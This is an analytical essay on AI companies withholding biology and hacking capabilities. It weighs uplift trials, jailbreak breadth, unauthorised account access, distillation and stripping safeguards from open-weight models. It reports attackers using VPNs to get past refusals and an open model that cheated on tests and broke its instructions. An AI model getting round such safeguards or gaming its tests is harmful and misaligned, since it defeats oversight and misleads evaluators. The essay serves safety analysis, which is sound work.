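The US intelligence community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment takes a similar view, according to Anthropic's summary. It says that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and that advances such as synthetic biology "could lead to novel biological threats". Anthropic adds that frontier AI could accelerate those programmes, but this seems to be the company's own inference. The assessment is better evidence that the programmes exist than that they need Claude.

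States can also get around the problem of aiming, for example by using anthrax, which hardly ever passes from person to person. When a Soviet military plant leaked anthrax in 1979, at least 60 people died nearby, but no epidemic followed. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. A state could use an agent like that for sabotage or assassination and deny it for years.

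Preparing a vaccine in advance is less promising. A government could secretly vaccinate its leaders and perhaps some of its soldiers, but it could hardly do the same for a whole country. A virus circulating among billions of people might also evolve to escape the vaccine. Even if the vaccine kept working, the leaders would be governing a country whose trading partners had collapsed.

The value of a biological weapon as a threat is harder to dismiss. A regime that expects to be overthrown, or a group that doesn't care whether it survives, can credibly make a threat that would be suicidal for a secure government to carry out. It would still have to prove that it had the weapon without revealing enough for others to prepare. If it managed that, the threat would be worth most to a weak state without nuclear weapons. The withheld hacking ability mainly helps agencies that are already good at hacking,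 whereas a biological weapon would do more for actors that have few other ways to threaten anyone.

### Anthropic's reasons for the wider block

Anthropic gave two reasons in June 2026 for extending its block from weapons questions to most of biology and chemistry. It was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors would seek help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work.

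Neither reason is mainly about amateurs. The Anthropic system card for Mythos 5 uses two thresholds:

- A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed it, while saying that it is hard to be sure.
- A model crosses the second if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short, but found this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

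Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 could probably help expert teams develop new weapons faster and with a materially better chance of success. The wider block is a response to that concern.

In August Anthropic went further, saying its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. The post describes no new experiment, so the claim probably rests on the tests Anthropic ran before launch. This is consistent with the June judgement, because a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best people. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the second threshold either.

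Anthropic's September threat report gives some evidence about who wants this help. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude for a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Claude refused, and the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

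The article's headline is worded more confidently than its text. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions partly because exposure could harm legitimate research, and researchers use many of the same methods to develop vaccines. Still, the cases suggest that the safeguards stop some trained scientists with institutional backing, though the cases provide no evidence about people who never used Claude.

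The safeguards are a weaker barrier to the most capable states. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It could do so by stealing the weights, for instance, which a classifier on the public version would not prevent.

### What the trials with novices found

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That result did not show whether an untrained person could use such a model to do anything in a laboratory.

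Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial on this question. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

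In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Specialists and expert forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through nearly every stage. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

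Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against enormous help from 2025 models, but it can't distinguish between no help and a doubling of the success rate.

AI made a much larger difference when novices worked only on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, which is a little larger than the ratio of accuracies. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1% and experts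 without it 22.2%. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

Neither trial compared models with and without safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers off, while Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards in place. Subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless, because answering questions and growing cells are such different tasks.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless infer too much from their finding that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse, but the 89.6% includes participants who never mentioned safeguards, and the models came from a period when Anthropic deliberately blocked very little biology. We can't tell from this figure how Fable's much broader classifiers would have performed.

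### What the company trials add

Anthropic's own trials use newer models and people who know much more, but they are small and often lack a comparison group.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | 153 novices | Internet only | Classifiers off |
| Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 novices | Internet only | Safeguards on |
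| Planning a biological catastrophe | Five teams of three | None reported | Helpful-only Mythos 5 |
| Planning a new chemical weapon | Ten chemists with doctorates | Three of the ten had internet only | Helpful-only Mythos 5 |
| Protecting rice from an engineered disease | Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Plant-disease specialists against other biologists, all with the model | Final Mythos 5, with refusal training |

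None of these trials compares a safeguarded version with an unrestricted one, so none measures the withheld gap.

In the catastrophe trial, the teams reported that the model gave moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The chemists who had the model did significantly better than those who didn't, but the control group had only three people, so this result is weak evidence.

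The rice exercise had a defensive purpose, but it produced the most worrying result. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists narrowly won, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from everyone else's. On paper, a biologist with the model can do much of the work of a specialist in another field, though nobody tested whether the plans would protect rice.

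Mythos 5.1 is less useful to people who can't judge its answers. In Anthropic's tests, it gave over-optimistic plans and made large numerical errors. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

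Even if a model improved everyone's chances by the same proportion, experts would gain more in absolute terms. Suppose it makes any team 1.4 times as likely to succeed. Using invented starting chances, a novice group might go from 0.1% to 0.14%, and an expert team from 20% to 28%. The novices' small gain still matters because there are many more potential novice groups, but each expert team is a bigger worry.

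### How far the fallback model is behind

Nobody has compared the two versions directly, but several tests compare the withheld models with public ones. These tests give a rough idea of what someone loses when Fable passes a biology question to Opus.

On the virology test that Zhang and colleagues also used, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch, scored 47%. On one of two longer virology tasks, the older Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 (0.82 against 0.77). Anthropic attributes this to Mythos's shorter answers, which skipped steps the graders wanted.

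Tests with people suggest a somewhat wider difference. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which participants planned a virology protocol. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Since the older Opus did better than the newer one, some of the variation is probably chance.

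The system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports another planning exercise. Graders estimated that plans made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. But no plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the Mythos 5.2 plans were still unlikely to work.

These comparisons are about what the models can do, but Opus also has its own safeguards. When somebody asks Fable an ordinary virology question, Opus may well answer it instead, and the user loses the fairly modest difference in capability between the two models. When somebody asks for help with a weapon, the older and narrower classifiers should stop Opus too, so the user gets no help. Anthropic already blocked that help before June, so the wider block mostly replaced a very good assistant for research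 biology with a slightly worse one.

The difference could still be decisive for a team nearly able to do something terrible. If Mythos finds the one error that Opus misses, an average over many questions will greatly understate Mythos's value to that team.

### Why refusals cost defenders less than in hacking

*Beware delaying public deployment*, the post that urged early release of new models, suggests that biology favours attackers more than hacking does, but that refusing biology requests harms defenders less. Both claims seem right, for related reasons.

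Software defenders need much the same help as attackers, including working exploits, and once they have a fix they can send it to millions of machines within days. A refusal therefore deprives them of help they could use immediately.

People who protect the public from disease can do a lot without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous. They can monitor sewage for new pathogens, improve ventilation, stockpile masks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. When they need a new vaccine, designing it is only the first step. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, when most of the world was still waiting for a dose. A few months of exclusive access to a better model would not let defenders immunise everyone the way a software company can patch its product.

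The fallback model is also a much better substitute in biology than in exploit-writing, so biologists lose much less than penetration testers when they get Opus instead of Mythos.

The argument is stronger for the old, narrow block than for the new, wider one. Very few vaccine researchers need help building a weapon, but many need help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, which the wider block covers. Anthropic itself points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

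Verified access can reduce that loss, and it should be easier to arrange for biology than for cybersecurity. Work on dangerous pathogens mostly takes place in institutions that already have safety committees and licences, whereas almost every organisation with a computer network needs someone to defend it. In an outbreak, a public laboratory in a poor country might suddenly need the best model without having applied for access. Governments and companies could approve such laboratories in advance.

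### Who gains, and how to find out

A small team with one or two competent biologists but no specialists in other fields probably has the most to gain from the withheld biology. The rice exercise suggests that Mythos can fill some of those gaps, and such a team can't easily hire specialists without attracting attention. A complete novice would probably gain less, at least on the evidence from 2025 models. A weak state with a weapons programme might be able to work somewhat faster and make a more frightening threat.

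The strongest states gain comparatively little from the withheld biology. They already have specialists, they may be able to steal the model, and they have better ways to coerce a rival. But they have a strong interest in keeping the knowledge from others, since a plague could kill their citizens however many missiles they own. The United States would therefore benefit from the block even if none of its own agencies ever used the unrestricted model, whereas in hacking the NSA benefits from using Mythos while its rivals can't.

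A better trial could test much of this by randomly assigning trained biologists to three groups and giving them laboratory work outside their speciality. The first group would have the internet and the best freely downloadable model, the second would have the public version of Fable with its fallback, and the third would have the helpful-only version. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much help the safeguards withhold, and the difference between the first and third would show how much the unrestricted model adds to what anyone can already get.

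The tasks should involve harmless organisms, as they did in the study by Hong and colleagues, but Anthropic would have to set the classifiers to treat those tasks as forbidden. Otherwise the second group would get help that the safeguards are meant to block. That group should also be allowed to try jailbreaks, because a real attacker would try them.

Choosing people who can do some of the work would make the trial much cheaper, because it would need fewer participants. If the success rates were 6% in one group and 12% in the other, researchers would need about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues had groups of 76 and 77. If more capable participants raised the rates to 40% and 60%, about 100 people per group would be enough. A government laboratory could run the trial and publish the success rates while keeping the participants' methods secret.

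## How long the advantage lasts

A capability stops being exclusive once outsiders can get it by tricking the public version of a model into helping, getting into an account that has the restricted version, or using another model that is just as good. These routes differ a great deal in how much of the withheld capability they deliver and in how quickly a company can close them. Their existence is therefore not enough to support some people's conclusion that safeguards protect nobody for long and so give nobody much of an advantage.

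### Jailbreaks and the misuse of public models

In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of their operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study of the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. The public version of Claude did most of what the hackers wanted, so they did not need an unrestricted one. The campaign took place before Anthropic built Fable's classifiers, so it is better evidence about the safeguards of 2025 than about today's.

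Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak. In June 2026, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute made only partial progress in turning a narrow jailbreak, which works on one task or a few, into a universal one.

Anthropic's draft scale rates the seriousness of a jailbreak by its breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how little effort is needed to turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone else could discover it. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

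A jailbreak's breadth matters because a real intrusion has many steps. Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten of them trigger the classifier and each takes a day to get past. An attacker with narrow jailbreaks spends ten days on the first target and perhaps ten more on the next, whereas one with a universal jailbreak can attack the second target immediately. Still, a narrow jailbreak is valuable if it unlocks the one step that no other model can do. A skilled team can handle the remaining steps itself, so partial success like the institute's is more worrying from professionals than from novices.

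A jailbreak of a closed model usually doesn't last, because the company can retrain its classifier for every user at once. Anthropic did this within 18 days of the bypass that led to the export order. It also invites researchers to report new jailbreaks, but an intelligence agency that found one would keep it secret and use it sparingly. Open-weight models may help such an agency find jailbreaks, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can study them to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

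### Unauthorised access and distillation

In April 2026, people without permission got access to Mythos through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which mentions no actual harm and does not describe what the intruders did. They presumably had much the same model as Anthropic's chosen partners and did not need a jailbreak.

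A stolen login therefore gives fuller access than a jailbreak, but the model stays on the company's servers, and the company can cut the intruder off once it notices. Stolen weights would be far worse because the thief could use them indefinitely, although the copy would never improve.

Trusted-access programmes make stolen logins more likely as they grow. If 10,000 people had access and each had a one in 10,000 chance per month of losing their login to an intruder, there would be about one theft a month. (These figures are also invented.)

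Once a competitor has distilled another company's model, by training its own model on the original's answers, it no longer needs access to the original. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was distilled from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the suspicion. GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, so any distillation from it must have been quick.

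A competitor that trains its model on Fable's answers can't collect exploits if Fable refuses to write them, however many subscriptions it buys. But its model can still gain general skill at coding and reasoning from those answers, and the competitor can teach it hacking separately. Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blocking exploits in the public version therefore slows a competitor down but doesn't stop it.

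### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured the effect of removing the safeguards from open-weight models. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are much weaker than today's.

Researchers measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how accurately it answered harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. They multiplied the two to get a rough score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

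Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. The altered ones complied with up to 95%. Altering the models hardly changed their accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest model (one billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). If every altered model had complied 95% of the time, the score would have risen with size from about 0.52 to 0.81, while for most of the originals it stayed below 0.05. So the safety gap grew because larger models contained more knowledge, which the safeguards had only kept out of their answers.

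The score is only a proxy, because a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. It also gives credit for guessing, since random guesses get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Corrected for guessing, the largest model's score was about twice the smallest's. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that both families had fairly simple safeguards, but that others have found sturdier designs brittle too.

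Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained versions of the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Even these versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the specially trained versions, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

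The study was a sensible basis for releasing gpt-oss, but its results were reassuring because the model was weak, not because its safeguards held. The same test on a model as capable as Mythos would probably produce a very different result.

Current Chinese models hardly need altering to help with hacking. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking and found that their safeguards barely got in the way. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some multistage attacks in tests, though the model also broke its instructions in separate tests.

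Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but nobody can recall the model once its weights are released.

### How many months behind

Withheld capabilities therefore stay exclusive for about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Several organisations have estimated this lag by finding when a closed model first performed as well as the best open one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's estimates since 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the lags in its row of the table below come from comparing those models' release dates with GLM-5.2's.

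| Source and date | Lag in general ability | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | – | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months | – |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | – |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | – | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | – | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ on whether open models are further behind in hacking or in general ability, probably partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covered 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so public benchmarks may make the lag look shorter than it is.

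The difference in ability can grow even when the lag shrinks, because AI has been improving faster. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By a rough calculation, at the slower rate the best closed model had twice the ability of an open model eight months behind (the middle of the 2025 range). At the faster rate, a closed model has about two and a quarter times the ability of an open one 5.5 months behind.

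Money can make up for some of the difference. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was given a larger computing budget for the tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That equals about ten months of improvement at the recent rate of progress the study found, a doubling every 5.7 months. Open models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half the cost with Opus 4.6. A government with an open model and plenty of computers could therefore be closer to the frontier than the table suggests, at least if the owner of the better model spends less freely.

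### A timeline of withheld hacking abilities

An average lag conceals large differences between skills. The table gives dates for four hacking abilities, all in 2026.

| Ability | Withheld model | Match by a rival company | Match by an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | Mythos 5, 9 June | Unclear | GLM-5.3, announced 14 August |
| Completing a simulated 32-step network attack | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.5, 23 April | Kimi K3, July (one attempt in ten) |
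| Developing exploits for real flaws (ExploitBench) | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.6, by July | No clear match, but GLM-5.3 came closer in August |
| Turning Firefox's security fixes into exploits | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Unclear | GLM-5.3, reported 29 October (different test) |

The ability to find software flaws spread fastest. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% that Anthropic had reported for Mythos 5 about two months earlier. GLM-5.3's weights were due for release two weeks after the announcement.

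OpenAI's GPT-5.5, announced 16 days after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, matched it on the network attack. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, so their lead over the public was longer than 16 days, though OpenAI's staff must also have had GPT-5.5 before its release.

When a rival company matches a withheld capability, the first company loses its monopoly, but the public does not gain the same ability. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GPT-5.6 surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and that OpenAI reserved the model's strongest defensive abilities for its verified customers. The number of companies whose insiders had the capability rose from one to two.

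Kimi K3 appears four or six months behind on the network attack, depending on the measure. Its only complete success came just under four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but on average it got roughly as far as Opus 4.6, which dates from early February. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal with many possible victims, but a spy agency targeting one particular ministry needs a more reliable tool.

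The ability to write exploits has spread the slowest. In July, Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at writing exploits. Among the models Z.ai compared on ExploitBench in August, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3. The Fable 5 score must have come from the model without its safeguards, since the public version makes no progress on such tasks.

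By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox after security fixes were published but before they reached users' computers. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview turned 18 Firefox fixes into eight working exploits by itself. The two tests counted different things, so they don't show that the models are equally good. But anyone with about $1,000 and a suitable server could now use an ability that Dennison had thought was far off.

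No similar timeline exists for biology. UK AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other fields. The studies of refusals show that several open models will answer dangerous biology questions, but they don't show that the answers are right. The withheld biology capabilities could remain exclusive for much longer than the hacking capabilities, or an open model may already have most of them.

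### What happened after GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3's weights partly tested what withholding Mythos had achieved. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos by every measure, and that there was little public evidence of harm more than a month after the release. Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April.

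A rush of announcements of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which some people called Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. Many of the announcements may mean that defenders were finding more flaws, so they don't show that attackers were winning. Even a good exploit is only one part of an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

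Lambert's claim that the two models are equal is doubtful. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Barry is right, a quiet September is weak evidence of what an open Mythos would have done in April. Defenders also had nearly five months to patch before the weights came out, so even if the models were equal, the calm could mean that withholding worked rather than that it was unnecessary.

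People who favour open models think defenders will gain more from them in the long run. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replies in The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*) that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different victims, since a browser maker can send a fix to everyone within days, while a hospital may run the same vulnerable equipment for years.

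### Does a new gap open before the old one closes?

Open models seem to match each new hacking capability of closed models eventually, usually within a year. The advantage continues because companies keep improving their closed models. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

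The dates for Mythos fit this description. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, then released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A new restricted model arrived every two or three months, while by most estimates open models took four to seven months to catch up. By the time an open model matched one version, Anthropic's staff and trusted customers had at least one newer version. They would lose that lead only if open models caught up in less time than Anthropic took to release a new version, or if Anthropic stopped withholding anything.

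Anthropic's policy of mainly blocking capabilities that other widely available models lack has a similar effect. As those models improve, the company has less reason to block what they can do, but it continues to block what they still can't do. The public version can therefore become steadily more useful while insiders stay ahead.

The value of a permanent lead depends on the domain. Success in hacking depends on being better than the other side, because each new model can find flaws that defenders missed with the last one. A lead that lasts only a few months but returns with each new model could therefore be enough for an intelligence agency.

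A terrorist group that wants to make a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, even if others have better ones. Once an open-weight model can give that much help, Anthropic can't restore the protection by withholding a better one. A newer model might help with vaccines or detection, but those take time to reach people. So the biology safeguards may cause a single delay of unknown length, whereas the hacking safeguards can produce repeated advantages.

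A coup by company insiders would require a very large lead, and a few months is a small one unless AI begins to improve itself quickly.

### Measurements that would show who is right

Independent testers could give every new restricted and open-weight model the same private hacking tasks, with the same computing budget and no safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI already do something close to this. Companies would also have to disclose when their staff first used each restricted model, since insiders' lead starts then, not at launch. The gaps would be closing if open models began to match each restricted model before its successor went into use, but if they never did, insiders would always have a lead.

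The length of the lead still wouldn't show how much it is worth. To measure that, testers could let the best open-weight model search important software until it stopped finding serious flaws, have the maintainers fix them all, and then have the newest restricted model search the same software. Any flaws it found would represent the insiders' advantage. If the number of these flaws fell with each generation of models, the lead would be losing value even if it never disappeared.

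Researchers could repeat a biology trial with trained biologists and harmless organisms whenever a much better open model came out. They would need to decide beforehand what success rate would count as dangerous, because otherwise people could keep changing the threshold after seeing the results. Companies could report how many days of expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak and how many more days pass before they fix it. If finding one took a week and fixing it took a month, a competent attacker could have the withheld capability most of the time.
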